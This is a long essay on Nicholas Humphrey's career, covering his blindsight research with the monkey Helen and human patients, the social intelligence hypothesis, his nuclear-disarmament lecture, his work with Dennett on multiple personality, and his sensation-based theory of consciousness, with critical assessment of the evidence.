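# Nicholas Humphrey: his career and his theory of consciousness

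## Cambridge and the monkey who learned to see without a visual cortex, 1961 to 1974

Nicholas Humphrey (born 1943) is an English psychologist who has worked for some sixty years on how minds evolved and what they are good for. He is best known for three bodies of work. In the 1960s, as a doctoral student in Cambridge, he found that a monkey without a primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, could regain a surprising amount of sight. In the 1970s he argued that primate intelligence evolved mainly to deal with other members of the group, an idea known as the social intelligence hypothesis. He has spent most of his career since then on a theory of consciousness, which he hopes will explain why experience feels like anything at all and what an animal gains from the feeling. The theory began with his work on the monkey, and he still returns to her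 case. In November 2025 he published an argument based partly on films he had made of her half a century earlier.

Humphrey came from a family of scientists. His father was an immunologist, his grandfather A. V. Hill had won a Nobel prize, and six of his relatives were fellows of the Royal Society, according to Edge's *The human factor* (2006), a profile from the Guardian. In 1961 he went to Trinity College, Cambridge, on a scholarship to read mathematics and physics, but the course disappointed him and he switched to physiology and psychology. He wanted to study the biggest mystery in biology, which he decided was consciousness, and began a doctorate under Lawrence Weiskrantz, who was studying what monkeys could still see after brain surgery.

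### Two distinctions

Some terms that Humphrey settled on only later make the early experiments easier to follow. Phenomenal consciousness is experience that feels like something to the one who has it, such as the redness of red or the hurt of a pain. Humphrey uses "sentience" for the capacity to have such experience, though other writers use the word more broadly. Cognitive consciousness is access to one's own mental representations for judging and choosing, whether or not this access feels like anything. Humphrey explains it with global workspace theory, a model from cognitive science that he is "pretty sure" is right (Humphrey 2025, *Phenomenal consciousness*). On that model, the brain displays some of its representations in a common workspace, where a central processor can compare them and choose one course of action, and the display need not feel like anything.

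Humphrey also separates sensation from perception. Perception represents what is happening in the outside world, such as that the apple is red. Sensation represents what is happening to me, such as that red light is reaching my eyes and affecting how I feel. In ordinary seeing the two occur together, so there is little reason to think of them as separate until a case turns up in which one seems to be lost and the other remains.

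### Helen

Signals leave a mammal's eye by several routes. The largest runs through a relay in the thalamus, the lateral geniculate nucleus, to the primary visual cortex (V1, or striate cortex) at the back of the head. A much older one runs to the superior colliculus in the midbrain, the counterpart of the optic tectum that frogs and fish rely on. Weiskrantz pointed out in *Blindsight revisited* (1996) that the routes bypassing V1, though smaller, together contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve.

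In 1966 Humphrey was recording from cells in the superior colliculus and found that they responded to visual stimuli. If this older pathway contributed to vision in an intact monkey, it should still support some vision in a monkey that had lost its striate cortex (V1). Weiskrantz had removed the striate cortex on both sides of the brain in one of the laboratory's rhesus monkeys, Helen, and a year after the operation she appeared to be completely blind. This puzzled Humphrey, because a frog sees with its tectum, the equivalent of the superior colliculus, and Helen still had hers.

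He got his chance when Weiskrantz went away to a conference. By Humphrey's account, he sat with Helen, played with her, and gave her a treat whenever she tried to engage with him by sight. Within a few hours she was reaching for pieces of apple in his hand, and within a week she would reach out and touch a small flashing light. He and Weiskrantz published the first results in Nature as *Vision in monkeys after removal of striate cortex* (1967). *A little history goes a long way*, a 2020 history of consciousness research, lists blinking, changes in the pupil and reaching among the responses that Helen still showed. Blinking and pupil changes could be reflexes, but reaching for something in the right place is harder to explain that way.

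Humphrey went on working with the monkey when he moved to Oxford and then back to Cambridge, and he took her for walks. By the end she could run around an arena full of obstacles without hitting them and pick peanuts off the floor. The study lasted seven years according to his later accounts, and eight according to the abstract of the main paper. In 1972 New Scientist put her on its cover as a blind monkey that saw everything. Humphrey didn't believe the headline, and he called his article in the issue "Seeing and nothingness".

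Helen could find her way about but could not recognise faces or food, according to *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage*. She could still pick up peanuts, because that requires knowing where a small object is but not what it is. In his full report, *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex* (1974), Humphrey wrote that Helen had permanently lost "focal" vision, which serves to examine and identify things, but had kept "ambient" vision, which guides movement through the surrounding space. She also seemed unsure of herself, and when something frightened or upset her she would stumble about as if in the dark.

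The 1974 abstract describes Helen's ambient vision as "initially unexpressed", which implies that the capacity was there from the start and that years of play drew it out. Alternatively, practice may have rewired her brain and built a new capacity. Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, tested two macaques three to four weeks after removing part of V1 on one side. When a target appeared at an unpredictable moment on the affected side, the animals mostly failed to move their eyes toward it. When the central spot vanished at the same instant, as a cue that something had appeared, they moved their eyes more often, though usually late or in the wrong direction first. So some sight without V1 exists within weeks, and it shows mainly when the situation prompts the animal to try, much as Humphrey had prompted Helen. But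 this sight guided the animals far more crudely than Helen's guided her in the arena, so her years of practice probably did add something.

His guess about the anatomy has partly held up. In two macaques, blocking the signals that the superior colliculus sends onward through the thalamus reduced performance in the blind field. But according to *The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review by Derrien, Garric and colleagues, switching off the lateral geniculate nucleus in other monkeys without V1 abolished the responses. Some geniculate cells bypass V1 and project straight to other visual areas. The frog's pathway is therefore not the only one involved, and an account of Helen that mentions only the colliculus is too simple.

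Helen was also a single animal with a single lesion, and Humphrey, who judged her progress, was her teacher and companion. According to the abstract, the surgeon removed the striate cortex "almost totally", so the remaining tissue may have contributed to her vision. To find out how much was left, colleagues killed Helen and examined her brain while Humphrey was away. Forty years later he told the Guardian that he had found this disturbing, though he thought the research important. Weiskrantz notes that other monkeys have since shown residual vision after confirmed complete removal of the striate cortex. This shows that such vision exists, but not how far a typical monkey could progress with Helen's upbringing.

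### D.B., and who discovered blindsight

Helen could not describe what seeing was like for her. A human patient could, and Weiskrantz soon had one. D.B., born in 1940, had a malformation of the blood vessels at the back of the brain. In 1973 surgeons cut it out, taking tissue from the occipital pole forward for about six centimetres, and the operation cost him the left half of his visual field. (Humphrey places the damage on the left side of the brain and the blindness on the right. The surgical notes, which Trevethan and colleagues quote from Weiskrantz's book on the case, have it the other way round.)

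The work with Helen mainly contributed a way of testing D.B. An experimenter cannot ask a monkey what it sees, and can only offer it a choice and watch what it does. Doctors had always asked patients like D.B. what they saw, and the patients truthfully answered that they saw nothing. Weiskrantz instead got D.B. to guess about things on his blind side, despite his protests. In such a forced-choice test, the subject must pick one of a fixed set of answers on every trial, so with two options, somebody with no information will be right about half the time. D.B. guessed both the location and the shape of objects well above chance, which surprised him as much as anyone. The results appeared in the journal Brain in 1974. Weiskrantz named the capacity blindsight, meaning the ability to respond correctly to things in a part of the visual field where one reports seeing nothing.

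Humphrey thought D.B. had perception without sensation. He was struck that D.B. would not take credit for his success, as though the seeing had nothing to do with him.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a close friend and later a collaborator, wrote that Humphrey had discovered blindsight in Weiskrantz's laboratory. Whether he did depends on what counts as the discovery, and others have claims too. David Ferrier had reported as early as 1886 that a monkey could avoid obstacles and pick up a raisin within two hours of losing most of both occipital lobes. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver later ran formal tests in Chicago on monkeys without a visual cortex. Before Helen, the accepted view was that such monkeys, like patients with the same damage, could tell light from dark but had no spatial vision. Doctors in the First World War described soldiers who could detect movement in the blind part of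 their visual field. In 1973, a year before the paper on D.B., Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost measured a patient's eye movements at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and found a slight tendency to look toward stimuli he said he could not see, as Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind* recounts. At least one review, *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, credits those three with being first.

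Humphrey has a good claim to have shown how much a primate can do with its eyes after losing V1, and he says he began that work on his own initiative. But blindsight is interesting because of the gap between what people can do and what they say they experience. Helen could not have revealed that gap, whatever Humphrey suspected. Weiskrantz tested for it in D.B. and named the phenomenon. He later gave patients a second pair of keys to press on each trial to record whether they had been aware of anything. Dennett's sentence is too generous to Humphrey, who himself credits Weiskrantz with the decisive step.

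### Is blindsight only poor sight?

The early critics had mundane explanations. Light might scatter from the blind part of the field into the intact part, patients might move their eyes, or islands of V1 might have survived the damage. Weiskrantz had answers to all of these. The eye's natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves, provides a control for scatter. If a light that falls entirely on it goes undetected, no usable light is straying beyond it, yet patients reliably detect the same light in the blind field around that spot. The patient G.Y., who had lost V1 on the left in a road accident at the age of eight, could trace the path of a moving target with his hand all over his blind half-field. Surviving islands could explain this only if there were a great many of them, and scans found no activity in V1 when the targets moved there.

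A subtler objection grants that the vision is real but denies that it is unconscious. Perhaps a patient has some faint, odd experience but sets a high bar for calling it seeing, so he says "no" when asked whether he saw anything, yet does well when forced to guess. Blindsight would then be normal vision, badly degraded. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) argued this in *Seeing without Seeing?*, based on a patient, G.R., who showed the usual pattern of blindsight on standard tests. When they let her grade the clarity of her experience instead of answering yes or no, her accuracy depended on her reporting at least some awareness.

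The reply comes from signal detection theory, which separates an observer's ability to detect a stimulus from their willingness to say "yes". Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. In the simplest version of the theory, a more cautious observer has fewer hits and fewer false alarms but the same d′, so caution alone should not make sensitivity differ between a yes-or-no test and a forced choice. Derrien and colleagues report that patients' sensitivity is better in forced choice, even after correcting for the fact that choosing between two alternatives is easier. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same gap in two macaques with identical stimuli in both tasks. The gap disappeared when they showed the animals barely visible stimuli on the healthy side, which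 is about as close as one can get to degraded normal vision.

This seems to me a serious problem for the view that caution explains everything.

Patients do sometimes experience something on the blind side. In a December 2025 study, *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, all eight patients reported some vision or non-visual sensation there at least occasionally, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials. G.Y. was aware of fast movement in his blind field. He was unaware of slow movement but could still judge its direction well. Some patients do seem to see without awareness under some conditions, but this doesn't describe everything they do.

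Monkeys cannot deny having seen something, so the evidence from them is more indirect. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig trained monkeys that had lost V1 on one side to press a "no light" panel when nothing appeared in their healthy field. Weiskrantz describes how the monkeys also pressed it when a light appeared on the blind side, even though they could locate such lights very well. That fits blindsight, but it would also fit a faint experience too unlike the lights they had trained on for them to report it as a light. In a later experiment, *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, monkeys learned from a signal in the blind field that they had found a hidden target, but they kept searching as if they did not quite trust the signal, a hesitancy that recalls Helen's. Neither test would have worked on Helen, because she had no healthy half of the visual field to compare with the blind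 one.

### The films again

For most of his career Humphrey treated blindsight as simply the absence of visual consciousness. In 2025 he partly changed his mind. Going back over the films, he noticed Helen dithering. In one scene she approaches an obstacle, pauses, leans left, leans right, and goes left. In another she stares at a peanut just out of reach, prepares to extend her arm, and holds back. He thinks "chooses" is the obvious word for this, and that she could only have chosen between alternatives if she was cognitively conscious of them. On this reading, Helen knew what was in front of her but had no visual sensation of it. He draws the same conclusion about the sight of frogs, and denies that most other animals have phenomenal consciousness.

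If Helen had access to what she saw, we need to explain why D.B. did not. Humphrey suggests that because nearly all human patients have damage on only one side, their normal vision on the other side dominates and keeps them from noticing that they have access to anything in the blind field. Testing this requires finding a person who has lost V1 on both sides.

One such person, T.N., had two strokes at the age of 52 that destroyed his visual cortex on both sides and left him, in his words, in "total darkness". Alan Pegna, who first studied him, found that he could guess the emotions on people's faces. Scientific American's *Blindsight* relates that Weiskrantz's and Humphrey's work with a monkey inspired a later experiment, in which researchers persuaded T.N. to walk down a corridor without his white cane. Weiskrantz followed close behind, and T.N. avoided the obstacles in his way.

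De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna report the newer observations, which concern colour, in *On the bright side of blindsight* (2024). Young (2025) describes them in *Blindsight colour perception opens up new questions about vision*. An experimenter put a red and a green block of Lego on a table and asked T.N. to reach for the red one. He insisted that he could not, because he saw no blocks. When asked to try again, he looked down, said "it's here", and picked up the red block in one movement. He sometimes spent up to a minute turning other objects over and holding them at different distances before he reported a colour. He identified red repeatedly, had difficulty with blue, and could not pick out green.

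For Humphrey, T.N. is the case his explanation needed, a man with no intact half-field who says he has no visual sensations anywhere, yet comments on what he perceives, sometimes without prompting. The case counts against the idea that people with blindsight can never access what they see. It is less clear that it separates cognitive from phenomenal consciousness, because T.N. said that one colour suddenly "pierced" his eye, which sounds much like a sensation. His examiners concluded that he was responding to colour as people ordinarily understand it and as he had before his strokes. Someone who thinks blindsight is degraded vision could accept that conclusion as it stands.

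The films are weaker evidence still. An animal can lean one way and then the other because two motor plans are competing in its brain, without any workspace in which it surveys them both. Humphrey was also watching films of his own monkey with a hypothesis in mind when he noticed the dithering. Derrien and colleagues report a more demanding test of G.Y. He did well when he could respond directly to an arrow in his blind field, but fell to chance when asked to give the opposite of the correct answer (to say "right" when the arrow pointed left). Humphrey can reply that G.Y. has damage on only one side, and on Humphrey's theory T.N. should pass. The observations of T.N. so far are informal, with tulips, books and Lego. De Gelder and colleagues would like to see other patients re-examined in a similar way, because they suspect that the standard tests miss abilities like his.

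## Gorillas, social intelligence and the campaign against nuclear weapons, 1967 to 1986

Humphrey became a lecturer in psychology at Oxford in 1967. After years of studying the effects of surgery on one monkey, he wanted to find out what monkeys would do if they had the choice. By his account in the Edge profile, something like making amends for the earlier experiments was on his mind. He also hoped that monkeys' tastes would help explain why humans care about beauty. In 1970 he returned to Cambridge as assistant director of the Sub-Department of Animal Behaviour, at Madingley, just outside the city.

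### What monkeys like to look at

Humphrey first described his method in Nature, in *Colour and Brightness Preferences in Monkeys* (1971). The monkey sat in a dark chamber facing a screen. Each press of a button showed one of two slides, in strict alternation, for as long as the monkey held the button down. A monkey would keep holding the button if it liked the slide, and let go and press again if it wanted a change.

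The monkeys strongly preferred some colours of plain light to others. Given a choice between red and blue, they usually kept the blue on the screen three or four times as long, as Humphrey reports in *The Colour Currency of Nature* (1976). Their order of preference was blue, green, yellow, orange, red. When he played loud, unpleasant noise during the test, they avoided red even more, and he concluded that red light was frightening them.

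His explanation is that red is nature's most common signal and an ambiguous one. It can be the colour of ripe fruit or a poisonous toadstool, of a sexually receptive female monkey's bottom or an aggressive monkey's open mouth. A blank red screen therefore alerts the animal to something important but gives it no context for working out what. Humphrey calls this a guess. People often rank red among their favourite colours, which seems at first to contradict it, but he replied that fashion distorts such answers. Tom Porter had tested African children and residents of an Oxford old people's home, on whom fashion probably had little influence, and both groups ranked colours much as the monkeys did.

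In *'Interest' and 'pleasure'* (1972), Humphrey separated two influences on what a monkey chose to watch. Interest depended largely on how much information the image held and faded quickly if nothing changed. Pleasure, or displeasure, depended on qualities such as colour and brightness and stayed stable. When the two conflicted, interest had the stronger effect, so monkeys would choose a film tinted an unpleasant red over a plain white screen. In *The reaction of monkeys to 'fearsome' pictures*, Humphrey and Keeble (1974) found that monkeys likewise looked at a frightening picture first and avoided it only once their interest had worn off.

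These are clear findings about attention and emotion, but Humphrey had been looking for a sense of beauty. In Nautilus' *What Makes Life Beautiful?* (2026), he recalled that he played the monkeys Bach and showed them Matisse, and they "didn't give a toss". In 1973, however, he had written that monkeys would work to see abstract paintings and preferred them to pictures of appetising but familiar food. Both reports could be true if the paintings attracted the monkeys only because they were new.

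### Beauty as rhyme

The monkeys had provided little evidence, so Humphrey argued mostly from human examples in *The illusion of beauty* (1973). A hungry dog laps up saccharine because it tastes like sugar, which is good for the dog. Humphrey proposed that a work of art might similarly be a substitute for evidence that helps an animal sort the world into kinds.

Animals have to classify things to predict how those things will behave. Humphrey reasoned that since classifying matters as much to survival as eating or sex, evolution should have made it enjoyable too. The most useful evidence for a class comes from things that are alike without being identical. Humphrey called this relation "rhyme", after the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins, who had written as a student that all beauty might by a metaphor be called rhyme. "Cat" rhymes with "mat", but not with "table" or with itself. In the same sense,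 the petals of a daisy rhyme with one another, and so do a composer's variations on a theme.

Some experiments supported this idea. Babies who have got used to a pattern enjoy small variations on it, and chicks that have imprinted on an object soon come to prefer a slightly different one. But these findings are about interest, in the sense of Humphrey's 1972 paper. Interest fades when there is nothing left to learn, whereas people go on enjoying a sonata they know by heart. The notion of rhyme is also so broad that almost any orderly scene, such as a full car park, has some of it.

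A radio version of the essay won the Glaxo Science Writers Prize in 1980, according to Closer to Truth's short biography, *Nicholas Humphrey*. Humphrey has not always given the same answer. *In search of beauty* (Ball, 2010) describes a magazine article in which he traced the appreciation of beauty to sexual selection, the process by which traits spread because they help animals win mates. He then returned to rhyme in a book, *Why Is the World So Beautiful?* (MIT Press, October 2026), where he finds it in rap by Eminem, great paintings and theories of physics. In his ArtsHub review, *Why do we find certain things beautiful?* (2026), Nick Haslam asks whether beauty is too broad to be explained, which is a reasonable doubt about a principle applied to both rap and physics.

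### The gorillas' easy life

At Cambridge Humphrey met Dian Fossey, who was studying mountain gorillas in Rwanda, and she invited him to her camp. Accounts differ on whether he went in 1971 or 1972. Closer to Truth and Edge say he stayed three months, but in 1976 Humphrey wrote of spending two months watching gorillas. He later said in *Our search for beauty is what makes us human* that he came back with big questions that he thought theory and philosophy would handle better than experiments.

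The main question was why apes are so clever. Psychologists had repeatedly shown in the laboratory that apes could reason creatively. But the gorillas seemed to lead the simplest life of any animal in the forest. They had plenty of food and few if any predators, and they spent their days eating, sleeping and playing. Humphrey had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of reasoning to solve a practical problem.

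He gave his answer in *The social function of intellect* (1976). He assumed that natural selection removes abilities an animal does not need, and concluded that something in the lives of apes must require their intelligence. He was trying to explain only what he called creative intellect, the ability to work out what must follow from a combination of events that the animal has never met. Many animals can infer that something will happen because it has happened before in similar circumstances, but creative intellect is rarer.

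Humphrey had once accepted the obvious explanation, that intelligence serves practical invention of the kind that kept Robinson Crusoe alive on his island, but he came to think that practical life mostly tests knowledge. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but when the researcher Geza Teleki tried it, he found no way to predict which probe would work or where to insert it. He had to learn by trial and error, and by copying an experienced chimpanzee called Leakey. In northern Zaire, people beat termite mounds with sticks, which sounds like falling rain and brings the termites to the surface. Somebody may once have reasoned this out, though Humphrey thought luck more likely, and everyone since has only needed to copy. He also argued that beyond a certain point extra cleverness brings no further practical benefit, writing that "Even Einstein could not get better than 100% at O-level",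 the exams that English pupils then took at about sixteen.

Learning by copying does require a group. The young need years of protection while they learn, and experienced elders to learn from. Several generations of relatives and rivals therefore live together, competing for food and mates while depending on the group to stay intact. Humphrey thought learned routines fail in these conditions, because the best move for one animal depends on how another will respond, and the other is adjusting its behaviour at the same time. He compared this to chess, where a player has to look ahead along a branching tree of moves and replies.

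The process then reinforces itself, because an animal's opponents belong to its own breeding population. If outwitting them leads to more offspring, the heritable traits responsible will spread, and later generations will face cleverer opponents. Humphrey called this a ratchet. He expected it to stop when social life took up too much time, since an animal that socialises all morning has to be at least twice as productive in the afternoon.

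The idea came to him partly from looking at caged monkeys. Helen had recovered good spatial vision only after he let her out of her cage, so he worried about the bare cages in which his colleague Robert Hinde kept groups of monkeys. Then he noticed that these monkeys had one another to manipulate and explore.

He also thought that minds adapted to bargaining with others would try to bargain with everything else. A gambler who keeps betting on red because red keeps losing is acting as if the wheel will eventually give in. The mistake is occasionally useful. Plants do respond when a gardener adjusts to them, so farming may have begun as a fortunate misuse of social intelligence.

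### Did social life make primates clever?

Alison Jolly had made part of the argument ten years earlier, in 1966. Drawing on her fieldwork in Madagascar, she pointed out that lemurs have social lives much like those of monkeys but are far worse at dealing with objects. She suggested that social life had come first and had shaped primate intelligence. Humphrey acknowledged in a postscript that she had anticipated him at several points, and referred readers to her paper. His essay was more influential. When Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten edited *Machiavellian Intelligence* in 1988, they called Humphrey's essay the most important single seed of much of the research in the book.

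In the same postscript Humphrey proposed testing his thesis by checking whether species with more complex societies have more intelligent individuals. He saw that wolves might be too sociable for their intelligence and orang-utans too intelligent for their social life, and he complained that there was no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence. He wanted a laboratory test of social skill, possibly using a robot that would change its behaviour in response to the animal's.

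Later researchers mostly used cruder measures, taking brain size as a proxy for intelligence and group size as a proxy for social complexity. In 1992 Robin Dunbar compared 36 primate genera and found that those with a relatively large neocortex lived in larger groups, while ecological factors did not explain the differences. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues ran a similar comparison on more than 140 species, using newer family trees. They found that diet predicted brain size, with larger brains in fruit-eaters than in leaf-eaters, but several measures of social life did not. The same year, Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton used two large datasets and found that brain size was linked to diet and the size of an animal's range, but that group size had little effect. Their results varied with the dataset, which is a reason for caution about all these studies.

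On balance, this evidence counts against social life as the main cause of large primate brains. It also suggests where Humphrey's reasoning may have gone wrong. Mountain gorillas live among the leaves and stems they eat, so he was watching an ape with an unusually easy food supply. He mentioned only in brackets that the gorillas had to know where to find their food. Finding food is much harder for an ape that depends on scattered fruit that ripens at different times.

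Group size is a poor measure of the social calculation he described, though, because thousands of animals can graze together without plotting against each other, while the members of a small group may scheme often. Such calculation may well have favoured cleverer primates even if group size doesn't reflect it.

### Introspection as a way of reading others

The 1976 argument does not depend on consciousness, which Humphrey introduced in *Consciousness Regained* (1983), a collection of his essays, and *The Inner Eye* (1986). He claimed that introspection evolved as a means of understanding others. An animal that can observe its own mind can use it as a model of other minds like it. If it knows what fear or jealousy leads it to do, it can guess what a frightened or jealous rival will do. Edge summarizes the theory as saying that we know what is going on in our own minds so that we can manipulate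 other people and avoid being manipulated. The theory proposed a use for consciousness that natural selection could act on, when most scientists still avoided the subject.

Humphrey's own comparison with chess suggests a problem, because a chess program looks ahead through moves and replies without any introspection. An animal might similarly learn from experience what a rival does after baring its teeth. Or its brain might apply its own decision-making machinery to the rival's situation without the animal being conscious of it.

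People born unable to feel pain provide something close to a test of Humphrey's claim. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported in 2006 that such patients were about as ready as anyone else to infer pain from facial expressions. But when they watched videos of painful events in which the victim showed no reaction, their ratings of the pain were lower and more variable than other people's. It seems that people can recognise a state they have hardly ever been in, and that personal experience helps when the outward signs are missing. This fits a weaker version of the claim, that introspection makes people better at reading minds but is not required for it.

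The weaker version still doesn't explain feeling. To use my own fear to predict what a rival will do, I need to know that I am afraid and what fear makes me do. In Humphrey's current terms, that requires only cognitive consciousness, and the fear need not feel like anything.

### The bomb and the resignation

In the late 1970s Humphrey became active in the campaign against nuclear weapons. BBC2 broadcast his Bronowski Memorial Lecture, *Four Minutes to Midnight*, on 23 October 1981. The title refers to the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to show how near it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Humphrey asked why people who expected a nuclear war did so little to prevent it, and left military strategy to others. Nearly half of British adults thought there would be a nuclear war in their lifetime. In a survey for the magazine New Society, 70% said they were worried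 about nuclear weapons, but nine out of ten of these thought nothing could be done or were unwilling to do anything.

Humphrey blamed four inhibitions. The first was incomprehension and denial. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb would have fitted into a cricket ball, and it killed 140,000 people, about as many as lived in Cambridge. Humphrey said he could not connect those two facts. People who do grasp some of the danger may shut it out, because they cannot devote themselves to their children while believing there will be no future. Others stay quiet out of embarrassment, since anyone who keeps raising the subject risks mockery. The remaining two inhibitions were helplessness and what he called the Strangelove syndrome, a latent admiration for the bomb.

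The psychology is plausible, but some of his evidence is thin. When Captain Cook's ship sailed into Botany Bay, the Aboriginal people fishing there scarcely looked up, yet they became alarmed when Cook lowered his rowing boats. Humphrey inferred that the ship was too monstrous for them to take in. They may instead have seen that a passing ship was no immediate threat and that a boatload of strangers could be. The survey answers also have a plainer explanation. One person's protest is very unlikely to change a government's defence policy, so many of those who said nothing could be done may have been estimating their own influence correctly.

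Humphrey and the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton edited *In a Dark Time* (1984), an anthology of writings on war and peace that won the Martin Luther King Memorial Prize. In 1982, Channel 4 had invited Humphrey to write and present a ten-part series on his theory of consciousness. According to Edge, he asked Cambridge for leave and resigned when it refused. He left in 1984, and the series, also called *The Inner Eye*, aired in 1986.

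## Work with Daniel Dennett, a first theory of sensation, and studies of belief and healing, 1987 to 2005

After leaving Cambridge, Humphrey had no academic post in England. In 1987 he joined Dennett at the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University, near Boston. He had helped to run a department and didn't feel entirely good about now being a research assistant, but in *The Thick Moment* (1996) he remembered it as a wonderful time. Both men soon started books on consciousness. They also spent about a year looking into whether one body can have several selves.

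### Several selves in one body

American psychiatry had recognised multiple personality disorder as a diagnosis since 1980. A patient with the disorder has two or more distinct personalities, each in control at different times. Usually a "host" is in charge for most of the day, and "alters" with their own names and manners take over when the host cannot cope. The host often remembers nothing of these episodes. Psychiatrists had reported about 200 cases by 1980 and 4,000 by the end of the decade. Most patients were women, and most said they had been abused as children.

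In October 1988 the two men attended a Chicago conference on the disorder with more than 500 psychotherapists. They also met several patients, whom they describe in *Speaking for Our Selves* (Humphrey and Dennett, 1989). One, Gina, had a male alter called Bruce. When they asked Bruce which public toilet he used, he admitted that he used the Ladies and explained that something had gone wrong with his anatomy. Another patient switched three times in half an hour. They found themselves addressing her as a man, a woman or a child, partly out of politeness and partly for fear of driving the alter away. At meals, therapists compared how many multiples they were treating and told stories of satanic cults. Humphrey and Dennett did not believe the cult stories and were bothered that hardly anyone challenged such claims.

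In their account of the self, Humphrey and Dennett argued that the brain has no central supervisor, just as a termite colony builds mounds and organises raids with no termite in charge. A nation has no single controller either, but it still benefits from a head of state who speaks for it abroad and represents its parts to one another. They proposed that a person needs a similar figurehead, a "Head of Mind", to deal with other people. In the brain, this would be whichever subsystem currently controls the language system's output.

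A baby has no Head of Mind. As a child grows up, she and the people around her try out different versions of who she is, and normally one of them becomes Head of Mind through something like an election. If an abused child cannot fit her experiences into a single story, rival versions may keep replacing one another.

This gave Humphrey and Dennett criteria for real multiple personality. Different selves would speak for the person at different times. Each would have only indirect, patchy access to the others' memories, as one person has to another's mind. Each would claim the body's current actions as its own, believe in its own importance and convince other people of it. The selves would also differ in style, and probably in physiology. Humphrey and Dennett also asked, as a factual question, whether the splitting had generally happened before therapy. They knew of no case that met all the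 conditions.

The patients seemed sincere, and some small studies had found that handedness or brain activity changed along with the personality. The social evidence was much weaker. If selves exist mainly to deal with other people, husbands and workmates should have noticed the other personalities, but mostly they had noticed nothing very odd until a therapist made the diagnosis. Humphrey and Dennett saw how a therapist could create the condition. The therapist suggests to a hypnotized patient that some other part of them is causing the trouble, and that part then needs a name and a character to go with it.

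They called the diagnosis a fad within one psychiatric lobby, but still concluded that many patients were "genuinely split". They argued that a self's origin does not decide whether it is real. A patient called Frances had alters with Hebrew names because her father gave her a new Jewish name each time he abused her. They thought she would have been no less multiple if a therapist had suggested the same division to her thirty years later.

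Psychiatrists renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder in 1994, and it remains an official but disputed diagnosis. The philosopher Ian Hacking reported in 1992 that one of the doctors who treated "Eve", a well-known patient of the 1950s with three personalities, had denounced the later movement, while Eve joined it and developed 22 personalities. The psychologist Nicholas Spanos argued that patients learn the role from therapists and from the culture. The Bactra Review's review of *Brainchildren* presents Spanos's work as a challenge to Humphrey and Dennett, but they could accept much of it, since they had granted that selves created in the clinic are real.

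Memory is a bigger problem for Humphrey and Dennett, who had cited tests that seemed to show genuine amnesia between personalities. In 2003 Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested patients who reported such amnesia and found that what one identity learned carried over to another. By Humphrey and Dennett's first criterion, those patients did not have several selves, even if they sincerely believed they did.

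### From introspection to sensation

At Tufts, Humphrey gave up the view he had defended in *The Inner Eye*, that to be conscious is to have introspective knowledge of one's own mind. That view implied that a rabbit in pain or a baby crying for its mother was not conscious, and he couldn't persuade even himself of this. Dennett helped him state his old ideas more rigorously, and he then saw that they described a consciousness that "didn't feel like anything".

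The two men argued about it on weekend drives to Dennett's house in Maine. Dennett said that raw sensations, if they existed, left nothing behind and might as well never have occurred. Humphrey replied that he was having some at that moment. (They later argued about illusionism, the view that phenomenal properties seem to exist but are not real properties of brain states.)

In *A History of the Mind* (1992), Humphrey ties consciousness to sensation alone. According to Publishers Weekly, he claims that other mental activities become conscious only when "reminders" of sensation accompany them, as in mental imagery. To show that sensation and perception are separate channels, he drew on experiments in which blind people wore a small television camera connected to a device that turned its picture into vibrations on their skin. They learned to perceive things in front of them without any visual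 sensation. The experiments support the separation, since the same knowledge of the world can evidently come with quite different feelings, but they have no bearing on how the feelings evolved.

For that, Humphrey offered a history, which Campbell (2002) sets out in a review of *A History of the Mind*. It starts with an amoeba-like creature that reacted to a touch on its surface with a wriggle of acceptance or rejection. Later, nerves carried the signal from the surface to a brain, which sent a response back to the same place. Then the response stopped reaching the body surface and acted on the incoming sensory nerve instead. Finally, the loop ran entirely inside the brain, where activity could sustain itself for a while. Humphrey later developed this last step into a model in which the feedback settles into an attractor, a pattern it keeps recreating.

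On this theory, sensation is something an animal does. To feel a pain in the foot is to make a response that evolved from the way ancestral animals wriggled when part of the body was damaged. This would explain why a sensation belongs to the one who has it, has a location on the body, and is pleasant or unpleasant, since the original wriggle had the same features. Humphrey thought the quality of our sensations also preserves useless traces of ancestral responses, much as modern buildings keep features of Greek temples. He therefore doubted that engineers could design a machine with conscious feelings much like ours.

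*A History of the Mind* won the British Psychological Society's book award, according to Humphrey's page on the book; lists of the award give the year as 1993. Reviewers disagreed sharply. Colin McGinn, in *Getting the wiggle into the act* (1992), agreed that basic sensation was the right place to start, but called the theory "a dismal failure" that looked plausible only because it was obscure and circular. Kirkus Reviews objected that people who are daydreaming or working through a theorem are conscious without sensing anything. Humphrey's idea of "reminders" can explain daydreaming, which is full of images, but working through a theorem is harder for him to explain.

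Campbell was more sympathetic, and he identified the central issue in the dispute, which is Humphrey's claim that consciousness is the activity of these loops. If Humphrey is right, a creature with the loops and no experience would be impossible. Readers who find this identity obvious will think he has explained how consciousness arose, but others will ask why a response that felt like nothing when it moved a muscle should feel like something once it circulates in the brain. The 1992 theory offers no good explanation of this. It better explains why sensations have the form they do, given that we feel them.

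### A sceptic paid to study the paranormal

In 1991 Darwin College, Cambridge, received a large bequest for research in parapsychology, the study of alleged powers such as telepathy. In his review *Soul-Searching*, Tim Crane recalls the philosopher Hugh Mellor saying on BBC radio that a post in the subject would be like paying someone to find out whether the earth is round. The college settled the quarrel by giving the money to a sceptic, Humphrey, who took up the fellowship in 1992 to study why people believe in the paranormal.

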